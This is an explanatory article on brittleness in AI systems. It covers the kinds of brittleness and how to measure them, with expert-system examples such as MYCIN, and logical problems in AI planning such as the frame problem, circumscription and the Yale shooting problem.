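# Brittleness in AI: knowledge cliffs, graceful degradation and out-of-distribution failure

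## The four meanings of brittleness

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is brittle if it works well under the conditions its builders expected but fails when those conditions change, often where a person doing the same job would cope. Brittleness was a standard complaint about the expert systems of the 1980s, and researchers now make the same complaint about neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. The word covers four different failures. Accuracy may collapse at the edge of what a system can do. The system may make errors without any sign that something is wrong. A stray comma in the input may change the answer. Accuracy may also drop when a hospital or a bank feeds the system data unlike the data its builders used.

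John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave an early and much-quoted definition of brittleness in a 1983 lecture on expert systems. These programs were meant to embody a specialist's knowledge of a narrow field, which engineers wrote down by hand as if-then rules. When the "if" part of a rule matched the facts of a case, the program carried out the "then" part. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) granted that such programs often performed impressively inside their fields, but said that their lack of common sense made them "brittle": they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had first contemplated, and they usually did not recognise their own limitations.

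Limited knowledge and failure to warn users of that limit are separate complaints, and the first can hold without the second. When MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections, was given the name of an unfamiliar bacterium, it replied "unrecognized response", which warned the user of its limit. But for cholera it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and gave no warning that the patient needed anything else.

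Read literally, the first complaint is about the labour of making a finished program do more, not about wrong answers. Later writers turned it into a claim about performance. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's passage in *CYC*, but wrote of brittleness when a program meets problems its builders had not foreseen. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Humans at the Heart of Algorithms*, in its glossary entry *brittleness (expert system)*, describes expert systems as failing dramatically on information even marginally outside their domain. The word "marginally" is new, and it shifts the defect from having a limit, which every program has, to how steeply performance falls there.

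A neural network is a large numerical function made of layers of simple units. It has no hand-written rules. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs fit a set of examples. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing. The examples always come from a particular source, such as one hospital's scanners or the web pages of certain years. Statisticians describe that source as a probability distribution, called the training distribution. It is roughly equivalent to the scope that designers intended for an expert system, except that nobody writes it down.

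Neural networks drew two further complaints. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, called them brittle because they make unpredictable errors in situations that differ from their training data. She added that specially engineered changes to an input, which people cannot see or would think irrelevant, also induce errors. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) treats both complaints as the same problem expert systems had, one that applies equally to systems trained on large amounts of data. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, writing that language models have also turned out to be brittle, "but from different aspects".

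These distinctions matter because current authors use "brittleness" for different measurements. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines it as worse performance when inputs depart from the training distribution. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a language model's sensitivity to rewordings and typos that don't change the question. A model could pass either test and fail the other. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), on military systems, combines poor performance at the edges of competence with the difficulty of anticipating where those edges are, which is close to McCarthy's original pair.

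### Four definitions

Each of the four failures is defined by comparing two quantities. Let x be an input, f(x) the system's output, and accuracy the share of outputs that are correct.

A *sharp competence boundary* is a steep drop in accuracy over a small step in difficulty or unfamiliarity. (Writers on expert systems call it a knowledge cliff.) Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give a way to draw it. They rate each test question on 18 scales of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, with levels running from 0 to 5 and beyond, and plot a model's success against the level. The model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. A common formula for such curves is

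acc(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where d is the difficulty, a the ability and k the steepness. The fall from 90% to 10% accuracy then takes about 4.4/k levels. With k = 1 it stretches over most of the scale; with k = 10 it is over in less than half a level. A better model may have a higher a and exactly the same k, in which case its cliff has moved outward and is as steep as before.

The steepness depends on the scale, however. Stretching the difficulty axis turns any cliff into a slope, so a claim about sharpness needs a measure of difficulty that does not come from the system's own results. This is a good reason to prefer ratings like those of Zhou and colleagues, which depend on what a task demands and not on which models fail it. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) defines brittleness as rapid fall-off or collapse past a system's boundary, but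 notes that the boundary can be crisp or blurred, can move, and may be badly understood. The formula leaves out these real-world complications. A gradual fall with difficulty is one kind of graceful degradation; engineers also use the phrase for a gradual fall with noise or damage.

*Failure without warning* means that the system is wrong and gives no usable sign of it, such as low confidence, an error message or a refusal. Testing for it involves comparing the system's confidence with its correctness in two ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. In a calibrated system, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure calibration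 by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. They measure discrimination by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right answer has the higher confidence.

A useful warning depends on discrimination, which a model can have without good calibration, and vice versa. A model that attaches 80% confidence to every answer and gets 80% right is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which fifth of the answers to check. Another model might put 99% on all its right answers and 95% on all its wrong ones. It is poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 97% will catch every error.

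*Sensitivity to irrelevant changes* means that a system's output changes when someone alters the input in a way that leaves the right answer the same. If f is the system and t is such an alteration, the system is sensitive at any input x where f(t(x)) differs from f(x). Hergert and colleagues tested seven language models on a very simple task, deciding whether a word belongs to a short list. The models were right 98.6% of the time on average over more than 60 million prompts, but reordering a list could still cause an error. Llama-3.3-70B, released by Meta in 2024, answered correctly when asked whether "East" belongs to Hearts, Clubs and Spades, but incorrectly when the order was Hearts, Spades, Clubs. Newer and larger models also make this kind of error. Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, are less accurate when prompts contain typos or changes in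 spacing.

Average accuracy can miss this failure. Suppose that rewording the questions turns 10% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Accuracy is the same before and after, so the model gets a perfect score if robustness to paraphrase is measured as the ratio of the two accuracies, as Rabanser and colleagues do. Only a question-by-question comparison would reveal the 20% of answers whose correctness changed.

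*Poor transfer to new distributions* is a drop in accuracy when inputs come from a distribution Q rather than P, which is normally the training distribution. Inputs from Q are called out-of-distribution (OOD), but the term is vague unless one specifies how Q differs from P. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* distinguishes four kinds of difference. The inputs may change while the right answer for each stays the same, as when a clinic starts seeing older patients. How often each answer occurs may change, as when a disease becomes more common but looks the same on a scan. The relation between input and answer may change, so that a pattern of payments that used to be innocent now indicates fraud. Or an adversary may choose the inputs to cause errors.

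### Why none implies another

Transfer and sharpness are the easiest to confuse, since both concern unfamiliar inputs. Transfer is about how much accuracy drops from P to Q, while sharpness is about how suddenly it drops between them. Accuracy of 95% on P and 60% on Q is compatible with either a sudden drop or a gradual decline.

Each of these failures can occur alone or with others. An eight-digit pocket calculator fails abruptly when a sum needs a ninth digit, but it shows an error message. A speech recogniser can degrade gradually, getting slightly more words wrong with each increase in background noise, and give no warning that its transcripts have become less reliable.

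A program that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable may sometimes reverse its classification when a review's final full stop is deleted, even though its training data contained many reviews with one and many without. This is sensitivity without a change of distribution. A model for reading X-rays may lose accuracy at a second hospital. It fails only at transfer if its accuracy declines gradually as the scans grow less familiar, it assigns low confidence to the scans it gets wrong, and trivial changes to an image don't change its output.

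The film-review case depends on the training data containing some reviews without a full stop. If it had contained none, deleting the full stop would also have taken the input out of distribution, and the same error would count under both headings, as many real errors do. Although the failures are logically independent, they may still have common causes and tend to occur together in practice. Only measurement can settle whether they do.

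### Inaccuracy and inconsistency

A system that is right 60% of the time on every kind of input, and reports that accuracy, performs poorly but is not brittle. All four failures concern how performance changes or how well a user can foresee errors, and an overall accuracy score measures neither. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), which tested how much 12 language models take context into account in safety questions, found that accuracy on the static questions did not predict which models were brittle when the context changed.

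Romanou and colleagues offer a formula for separating plain difficulty from sensitivity. They give a model each question in many equivalent wordings, score every answer 1 or 0, and split the variance of the scores:

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

V(item) is the variance between questions after averaging each question's score over its wordings. V(prompt) is the variance between wordings of the same question, averaged over all questions. If a model gets one question right in every wording and another right in half of its wordings, the total variance is 0.1875. V(item) is 0.0625 and V(prompt) is 0.125, so two thirds of the variance comes from the wording. A question that the model fails in every wording is hard, but it adds nothing to V(prompt).

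Language models can give different answers to an identical prompt, partly because they usually choose words with some randomness. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that answers vary even with the randomness set to zero, because of rounding in the arithmetic and changing loads on the servers. Someone who tries each wording only once cannot tell whether a different answer comes from the wording or from this variation, so V(prompt) from single runs is an upper limit on the effect of wording. Repeating each wording as well makes it possible to separate the two.

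Rabanser and colleagues measure run-to-run consistency by scoring each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the system solves it, and averaging over tasks. Two systems with 80% accuracy can have very different scores. One that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task in 80% of runs scores 0.36. The first system's failures are much easier to work around because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

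### Different tests, different remedies

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that AI systems rarely fail by ceasing to respond, which is the kind of failure companies are used to watching for. When a lender moves into a new group of customers, its credit model keeps returning decisions at the usual speed, but their quality declines and an uptime monitor doesn't detect the change. To detect it, the lender has to monitor the model's inputs and the calibration of its outputs, and decide in advance how much miscalibration counts as a service failure.

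Calibration checks will not find the other failures. In their study of AI agents, language models that act through software tools, Rabanser and colleagues needed a separate procedure for each property. They ran every task five times to measure consistency and paraphrased every task five ways to measure sensitivity to wording. They also deliberately injected tool faults and asked the agent to rate its own confidence at the end. Finding a sharp boundary requires a different test, with tasks graded by difficulty and many of them near the point where accuracy starts to fall. Testing transfer requires correctly labelled cases from the place where people will use the system.

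"Robustness", the usual name for the absence of brittleness, has the same ambiguity. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on the robustness requirement in the European Union's AI Act, collects definitions that range from stable performance under variations in the input to the ability to handle unforeseen shifts in real-world data. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) uses separate terms, with "stability" for how much the output moves when the input changes slightly and "robustness" for graceful degradation near the edge of the design domain. A buyer who asks only for "robustness" may not notice that a supplier has demonstrated stability but not graceful degradation.

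The remedies differ, as the tests do. If a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones well, abstention (declining to answer, or handing the case to a person) can make a steep boundary tolerable, as the calculator's error message does. Abstention does not help the film-review program if its confidence is equally high with and without the full stop. That program needs training on pairs of reviews that differ only in punctuation, or a step that standardises punctuation before classification. Training on more scans from the second hospital may fix the X-ray model. The speech recogniser could be adequate at its present accuracy if it marked the words it was likely to have got wrong.

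## Expert systems at the edge of their knowledge

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s, first for bacterial infections of the blood and then for meningitis, and it became the prototype for many later expert systems. It warned its user about an unfamiliar bacterium but not about cholera, because of how it reached its conclusions and what it checked along the way.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

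A MYCIN rule connects evidence to a conclusion, for instance symptoms and a laboratory result to the presence of Streptococcus. The program applied its rules by backward chaining, working from a question back to the facts. To find out which organism was responsible, it collected every rule that concluded an organism's identity and checked the "if" part of each. If a condition was unsettled, it became the new question, and MYCIN collected the rules relevant to it. If the rules gave no answer, the program asked the physician.

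Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so each rule carried a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties x and y, the combined certainty is

x + y(1 − x)

If one MYCIN rule supports a conclusion with certainty 0.6, a second rule at 0.5 closes half of the remaining gap to 1, raising the total to 0.8. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never passes 1. *Major Lessons from This Work*, by MYCIN's builders, warns that the method depends on only a few rules applying at once. Twenty-one rules at 0.2 each push a conclusion past 0.99, so when there is a lot of weak evidence, every hypothesis ends up near 1.

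To ask fewer questions, MYCIN also dropped any line of reasoning whose certainty was 0.2 or less. Two rules that each support Streptococcus with a certainty of 0.1 give it a combined certainty of 0.19, which leaves it off the list of suspected organisms. A third such rule would raise the certainty to 0.27 and put it on the list. The builders admitted that the 0.2 cut-off was arbitrary.

The medical experts who supplied MYCIN's certainty numbers were estimating how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion after seeing the evidence. The builders later decided that these estimates mixed the likelihood of an infection with the danger of leaving it untreated. They trusted the totals to sort hypotheses into high, medium, low and no support, but a physician could not read a total of 0.8 as an 80% chance that MYCIN was right.

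### Two inputs beyond its knowledge

Physicians answered MYCIN's questions with single words or standard phrases, so the program could compare each answer with the ones it accepted. A name missing from its vocabulary produced the message "unrecognized response". McCarthy gives the example of the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which medicine came to understand only after MYCIN was finished.

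This warning works only if the physician already knows the organism and types its name. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN had a fixed list of 120 organisms and looked for evidence for or against them. If a physician had needed MYCIN to identify an organism that wasn't on the list, no rule could have pointed to it, and the program would have considered only the 120 wrong ones without warning that the right one was missing.

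The list of organisms was also much wider than MYCIN's detailed knowledge. Rules linked only 25 of the 120 organisms directly to evidence, and MYCIN handled the others through tables and the results of earlier cultures. Checking a name against the vocabulary therefore shows whether the program could read it, but not whether it could handle that organism well.

Cholera passed the check, and MYCIN recommended tetracycline. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that. McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, explains that the damaged intestines lose fluid while the antibiotic is working, and that this loss is likely to be fatal.

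The advice looks like any other MYCIN recommendation. A sample consultation in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* ends by recommending gentamicin every eight hours for ten days, with a dose calculated from body weight and a note to change the dose in renal failure. MYCIN could attach a caution to a drug only if someone had written one.

MYCIN could not distinguish the cholera case from a routine one because it had no terms for what made the case different. According to McCarthy, its variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for illness or death. Its rules turned information about a patient into a treatment without predicting what the treatment would do, so a physician could not ask it what would happen if the patient took penicillin.

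The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about such effects. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes the links between data and hypotheses as a procedural form of underlying disease models, to which one must appeal to justify them. MYCIN contained the links without the models. For an ordinary case of meningitis this hardly matters, since the doctors had already worked out what to do. It matters when a rule meets a case for which its reasons no longer hold, because nothing in the program represents those reasons. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, make a similar point about programs of MYCIN's type, whose explicit knowledge often comes without any statement of its limits. (The problem of listing every such limit in advance has its own literature.)

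Certainty factors did not help here. The physician had supplied the organism, so there was little doubt about its identity, and no factor measured whether MYCIN's rules could handle the case as a whole.

Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats as false anything it cannot derive from its facts and rules. Programmers usually implement this as negation as failure, where the program tries to prove a statement and, if it fails, proceeds as if the statement were false. This is sensible for a library catalogue, since a book that isn't listed is probably not in the library.

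MYCIN did not follow the assumption strictly. It could weigh evidence for and against a hypothesis, and physicians could leave a question unanswered. But a condition without enough evidence stopped a rule just as a false condition did. MYCIN's builders also recommended their method for problems that fit a "closed world", where a reasonably small vocabulary covers the whole problem. Cholera did not fit, because MYCIN could not express the patient's death. The program therefore never tried to prove it, and in effect treated it as irrelevant.

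How much this mattered depended on the user. McCarthy expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and to look elsewhere for a treatment. When he asked specialists whether MYCIN was fit to sell to doctors, some said yes, provided someone kept its medical knowledge current. Others said it was not close to usable because it could not detect its own limitations.

### Thresholds and the plateau

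Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum turned complaints like these into a general account of how performance depends on knowledge. Feigenbaum had worked on Dendral, a program that identifies the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, describe three levels that a program passes as its builders add knowledge about a task:

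- The *well-formedness threshold* is the minimum needed to state the problem at all.
- The *competence threshold* is the level of a typical practitioner. Up to this point each new piece of knowledge brings a bigger gain than the last.
- The *total expert threshold* is the level at which the program handles almost all the rare cases too. Knowledge beyond it adds very little.

In "On the Thresholds of Knowledge", Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules would take a program past the competence threshold on many useful tasks, and that as many again would take it much of the way to total expertise. This would explain why expert systems were practical to build. They thought most systems in use lay between the two levels.

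Their main numerical example is a single Dendral problem, finding the structure of a molecule with the formula C20H43N. The table gives the number of candidate structures left after each body of knowledge is added.

| Knowledge added | Candidates left | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | – |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom can form) | 14,715,814 | 2.9 |
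| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 11.5 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 | 1,074,648 |

The figures are good evidence that specific knowledge can replace an enormous search, but weaker evidence for the thresholds. Almost all of the reduction comes from the last step, with no sign of the diminishing returns that are supposed to set in after competence. The table also gives only one order of adding the knowledge, so it doesn't show how much the resonance rules would have narrowed the search without the others. And it counts the remaining candidates rather than measuring accuracy.

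Lenat and Feigenbaum describe expert systems as brittle because they operate on a high plateau of competence until they reach the limit of their knowledge, and "then they fall off precipitously". People have a broader plateau and fall more gracefully, because they can draw on layers of weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then look up the components in a handbook, then think of the current as water and look for leaks, and finally switch the circuit off and on or hit it.

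The thresholds and the plateau belong to different curves. The thresholds are on the curve of performance against knowledge, which is plotted by adding rules while keeping the cases fixed. The plateau and its edge show how performance changes with distance from the domain, when the rules stay fixed and the cases become less and less like the ones the rules were written for. The shape of one curve doesn't determine the shape of the other. More rules about rare kinds of meningitis would improve MYCIN's advice on meningitis without changing its advice on cholera.

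Lenat and Feigenbaum's remedy, which they call the Breadth Hypothesis, was a proposal to give programs about a million pieces of general knowledge, so that a program with no specific rule for a case could use a general one or reason by analogy. In one of their examples, a factory scheduling program must deal with a milling machine that has had a hole accidentally drilled through its base plate. Most people would see that the machine can still work on a large part but not on a small one that might fall through. A typical expert system represents the machine at only one level of detail and can't adapt.

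In "On the Thresholds of Knowledge," Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum acknowledged that they had less hard evidence for their breadth hypothesis, which holds that coping with unexpected situations requires general knowledge and analogy, than for the value of specific knowledge. They wrote that they would call the hypothesis a principle if the evidence were equally strong. Their best-known illustration of an expert system outside its field is hypothetical. A skin-disease program, they wrote, "might" diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

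### Measured evidence for the cliff

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes an unusually careful test of the system. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and one each from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

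The raters accepted MYCIN's prescription in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65%. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, with a best score of 62.5%, and the student got 30%. MYCIN's drugs also covered the treatable organism in every case, while the student's missed it in three. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are few, but the result supports the claim of a high plateau, at least relative to human specialists.

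Yu and colleagues' evaluation of MYCIN did not test the program at the edge of its knowledge, because every patient had infectious meningitis, which its rules covered. Testing for a knowledge cliff would require cases increasingly unlike meningitis, ordered by someone who had not seen the program's output and judged by blind raters, as in that evaluation. Human specialists would also need to work on the same cases, since Lenat and Feigenbaum claim that people's performance declines more gradually. Their description of the knowledge plateau includes no such measurements, and McCarthy's cholera patient is only one case.

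MYCIN seems to have handled missing information well inside its domain. One of the ten patients had purpura, a purple rash that was an important clue to meningococcal meningitis. Yu and colleagues report that MYCIN would have treated for the disease even without this clue, based on the patient's age and spinal fluid analysis. The builders had designed the program with several overlapping lines of reasoning to the same conclusion, so that a few missing facts or faulty rules would do little harm. They also found that its advice did not depend on exact certainty factors, and told people writing rules not to worry about the difference between 0.7 and 0.8. So MYCIN degraded gracefully when data were missing or the numbers in its rules were slightly off, but its performance could still have fallen steeply at the edge of its domain.

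The Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called R1, later XCON, to work out which components a customer's computer order needed and how they fitted together. Bobrow and colleagues report that it configured over 97% of the orders for one family of computers, the VAX-11. That is an impressive record, but the company had built the program for these orders, and the figure doesn't show how the rest went wrong.

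Extending R1 to new types of computer took more rules than its first prototype had contained. The prototype had about 750 rules and was largely specific to one computer model. Its builders later added some 2,500 more, about 35% of them (roughly 875) to handle new types of computer. This supports McCarthy's original complaint that expert systems are difficult to extend, and this difficulty is better documented than the knowledge cliff.

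### Whether the rules were to blame

Many critics in the 1980s blamed the brittleness of expert systems on the way they reasoned. MYCIN was "shallow" in their terms because its chains of reasoning were short and it had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. A "deep" system reasons from the principles of its subject. Bobrow and colleagues describe one called Sophie, which simulates how a device should behave and, when the real output differs, works out which part may have broken. These critics thought that programs like MYCIN could never degrade gracefully, handle novel problems or detect their own limits, and that only deep models would help.

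Karp and Wilkins (1989), in *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems*, examined this argument and found too little evidence for it. They concluded that the evidence showed only that the failures came from a general lack of knowledge. They also pointed out that first-generation systems, including MYCIN, Dendral and R1, already used most of the methods their critics called deep. They thought deep methods could usefully supplement shallow ones but not replace them.

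The cholera case fits this diagnosis fairly well. A rule to replace lost fluids when the organism is the cholera bacterium would have corrected the advice, though it would be as shallow as any in MYCIN. A deep model of infection that left out fluid loss would have led to the same mistake. Deep systems are also limited in what they represent, so depth doesn't guarantee graceful degradation.

But such a rule fixes only one case, and it isn't obvious that a program's lack of knowledge can be separated from the way it stores knowledge. *Common Sense Knowledge* argues that a rule like MYCIN's captures a fact only as part of one procedure. The fact that colliding objects often make a noise can help someone make a noise, avoid one or explain one. If engineers must rewrite a fact for each use, they will probably miss some uses, and the program will lack knowledge partly because of the format of its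 rules.

MYCIN's builders also conceded that, while redundancy could compensate for missing or incorrect rules, they saw no hope at the time of smoothly correcting a wrong conceptual scheme, one that lacks a necessary concept or works at the wrong level of detail. They added that they were always tempted to write more rules before rethinking the scheme. Karp and Wilkins may well be right that shallow reasoning did not cause the individual failures, but the missing knowledge may still be hard to add.

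John Holland, the computer scientist best known for inventing genetic algorithms, instead attributed brittleness to rules that stay fixed once engineers have written them. MYCIN could chain its rules in sequences that nobody had planned, but it could not combine parts of two rules into a third. Holland's alternative, the classifier system, also uses if-then rules, but it strengthens those that lead to good results and recombines parts of them to make new rules. Holland and colleagues claimed in their 1986 book *Induction*, quoted in Bull and Kovacs's *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, that such mechanisms allow learning without the brittleness of most expert systems.

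Recombining rules would help a program that already had the pieces of a better rule and could find out which rules work. MYCIN met neither condition in the cholera case. It never compared one patient's infection with another's, which McCarthy thought would make it difficult to modify the program to learn from experience. Even with a record of which patients died, it could not have produced a rule about replacing fluids by recombining rules that never mentioned fluids.

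## The frame and qualification problems

MYCIN could recommend a treatment without predicting its effects because the doctors who wrote its rules had already considered them. A program that makes its own plans must predict effects itself, so it needs a description of how actions change the world. In 1969, before MYCIN existed, John McCarthy and the logician Patrick Hayes found two difficulties in writing such a description. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged. The qualification problem is the difficulty of stating everything that must hold for an action to succeed. These were the first theoretical accounts of why a formal description fails when the world departs from it.

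### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving in formal logic that a course of action would reach its goal. In their notation, the situation calculus, a situation is the complete state of the world at an instant, and a fluent is anything that can differ between situations, such as the colour of a chair. In a simplified version, result(a, s) is the situation that follows when someone performs action a in situation s. Nobody could describe a situation completely, so the program works with a few facts about each.

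The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, an entry by Murray Shanahan, illustrates the frame problem with two actions, painting an object and moving it. A simpler version needs only one action and two facts. Suppose that a chair is red and in the house, and someone moves it to the garden. The programmer has written one rule about moving an object x to a place p:

position(x, result(move(x, p), s)) = p

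The program can now prove that the chair ends up in the garden, but it can't prove that the chair is still red. The rule is compatible with a world in which moving furniture turns it green, and a proof has to hold in every world compatible with its premises. To close the gap, the programmer must add a second rule, called a frame axiom:

colour(x, result(move(x, p), s)) = colour(x, s)

McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem while trying to prove that someone who looks up a friend's number and dials it will end up talking to the friend. Their premises included that the caller had a telephone, but the proof failed because they could not show that the caller still had it after opening the directory.

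They calculated that n actions and m fluents might require mn such statements. A program with 100 actions and 100 changeable facts could need slightly fewer than 10,000, since some actions do change some facts. Each new fact could require another 100 statements. This makes precise McCarthy's later complaint that expert systems are difficult to extend.

Some frame axioms are also false in unusual cases. For example, the axiom that moving a chair doesn't change its colour is false if the chair lands in a vat of paint. A programmer who thinks of this can add an exception, but then has to worry about other exceptions.

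### Conditions nobody listed

A second weakness of the telephone example was McCarthy and Hayes's assumption that dialling the right number leads to a conversation. They listed seven ways the plan could fail, such as a page missing from the directory or the caller being blind. They could add a condition to rule out each one, but they could always think of more ways it could fail.

*Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) calls this the qualification problem and illustrates it with a boat. The obvious rule is that people who board a boat on one shore and propel it across will end up on the other shore. The rule is false if the boat leaks or has no oars. A determined critic could also demand a condition about a hawk dropping cow dung onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. The usual example in later writing is a potato in a car's tailpipe, which stops the engine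 from starting. Drivers don't check for potatoes, and a rule that mentioned them would still omit other obstructions, such as rags.

The programmer could easily supply a missing frame axiom and knows that it is almost always true, but a missing precondition may be one that nobody has thought of, and it may be false in the case at hand. McCarthy suspected that the frame problem was a special case of the qualification problem, since one can say that a fact persists unless something changes it, but he had not fully worked out the reduction.

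A program could instead give the car a 98% chance of starting, without mentioning potatoes. McCarthy and Hayes objected that people don't ordinarily have the information needed to assign such probabilities. That objection is somewhat weaker now that programs can estimate frequencies from large amounts of data. In *Circumscription*, three years after the boat example, McCarthy added that we settle on the normal interpretation of a problem before we consider sea monsters, let alone how probable they are. This second objection still applies to any event missing from the list of possibilities.

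### Circumscription

McCarthy's own remedy was to let the program draw conclusions that its facts don't strictly prove. The rule has a single condition, that nothing prevents the boat from crossing, instead of a list of everything that must be right with the boat. The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. If it cannot derive a leak or any other obstacle, it concludes that the boat can cross.

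Circumscription turns this assumption into a formula. Let P be a property, such as preventing the crossing, and let A(P) be the known facts that mention it. Circumscribing P adds the following for every candidate property Φ:

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

If a property Φ fits all the facts that P has to fit, and applies only to things that P applies to, then P applies only to things that Φ applies to. This makes P as narrow as the facts allow. A possible world is minimal if there is no other possible world with the same objects and other properties in which P applies to only some of the things it applies to in the first. The program accepts a conclusion that is true in all minimal worlds.

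In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and circumscription lacks it. Adding the premise that the boat has a leak removes the program's conclusion that the boat can cross.

McCarthy's illustration is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A "dunce" proposes walking to a bridge. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and when shown the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Circumscription rules out these possibilities because neither the puzzle nor common knowledge implies that any such thing exists. But McCarthy noted that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has considered all the relevant facts. He thought circumscription could serve as a rule of inference in puzzles, but only as a rule of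 conjecture when someone has to cross a real river.

### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, extended the method to the frame problem by minimising abnormality. Let AB(f, e, s) mean that event e in situation s is abnormal with respect to fact f, in that it can stop f from being true. One rule then replaces all the frame axioms:

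true(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → true(f, result(e, s))

Facts persist unless something abnormal happens, and circumscription assumes as few abnormalities as possible. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) tested whether this approach gives the right answer in a very simple story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. They published a longer version of the paper in 1987.

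A person is alive at the start. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. Besides the persistence rule, the program knows that loading a gun makes it loaded. It also knows that shooting with a loaded gun kills the person and is abnormal with respect to being alive. Anyone would conclude that the person dies. But the axioms allow two minimal histories:

| | Intended history | Unintended history |
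|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | the shot ends a life | waiting unloads the gun |

Each history contains exactly one abnormality, and neither abnormality can be removed without adding another. Both histories are therefore minimal, and the program can conclude only what is true in both. It cannot infer that the person dies, only that either the shot was fatal or the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait.

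Without the wait, the gun is certainly loaded when it is fired, and the death follows by ordinary deduction. Adding the wait should make no difference, but the program can then no longer reach the right conclusion.

Hanks and McDermott found the same difficulty in two other logics for default reasoning, so the fault was not unique to circumscription. The intended history comes from working forwards in time and assuming at each step that nothing abnormal happens. One can reach the other history by first assuming that the shot was normal and then working out what must have happened to the gun. Minimisation does not give earlier events priority over later ones. Many researchers proposed repairs. Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, suggested that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about.

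### Reiter's solution

Raymond Reiter, who had invented one of the other logics, published a solution in 1991 that reasons by ordinary deduction. It uses one successor-state axiom for each changeable fact F:

F(result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ [F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)]

Here γ⁺ covers all the circumstances in which action a makes F true, and γ⁻ covers all those in which it makes F false. So F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. The axioms for the shooting story, with the added assumption that firing empties the gun, are:

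loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ [loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot]

alive(result(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬[a = shoot ∧ loaded(s)]

Waiting is neither loading nor shooting, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills. A program with 100 changeable facts needs 100 of these axioms instead of up to 10,000 frame axioms. Each axiom gets longer as more actions affect its fact, but most actions change few facts.

The solution depends on several assumptions:

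- The programmer has listed every way in which each fact can change. The "if and only if" turns a list of known causes into a claim that there are no others.
- No action makes the same fact both true and false in the same situation.
- Different names refer to different actions. Otherwise "wait" might be another name for "shoot".
- Actions happen one at a time and have definite outcomes.
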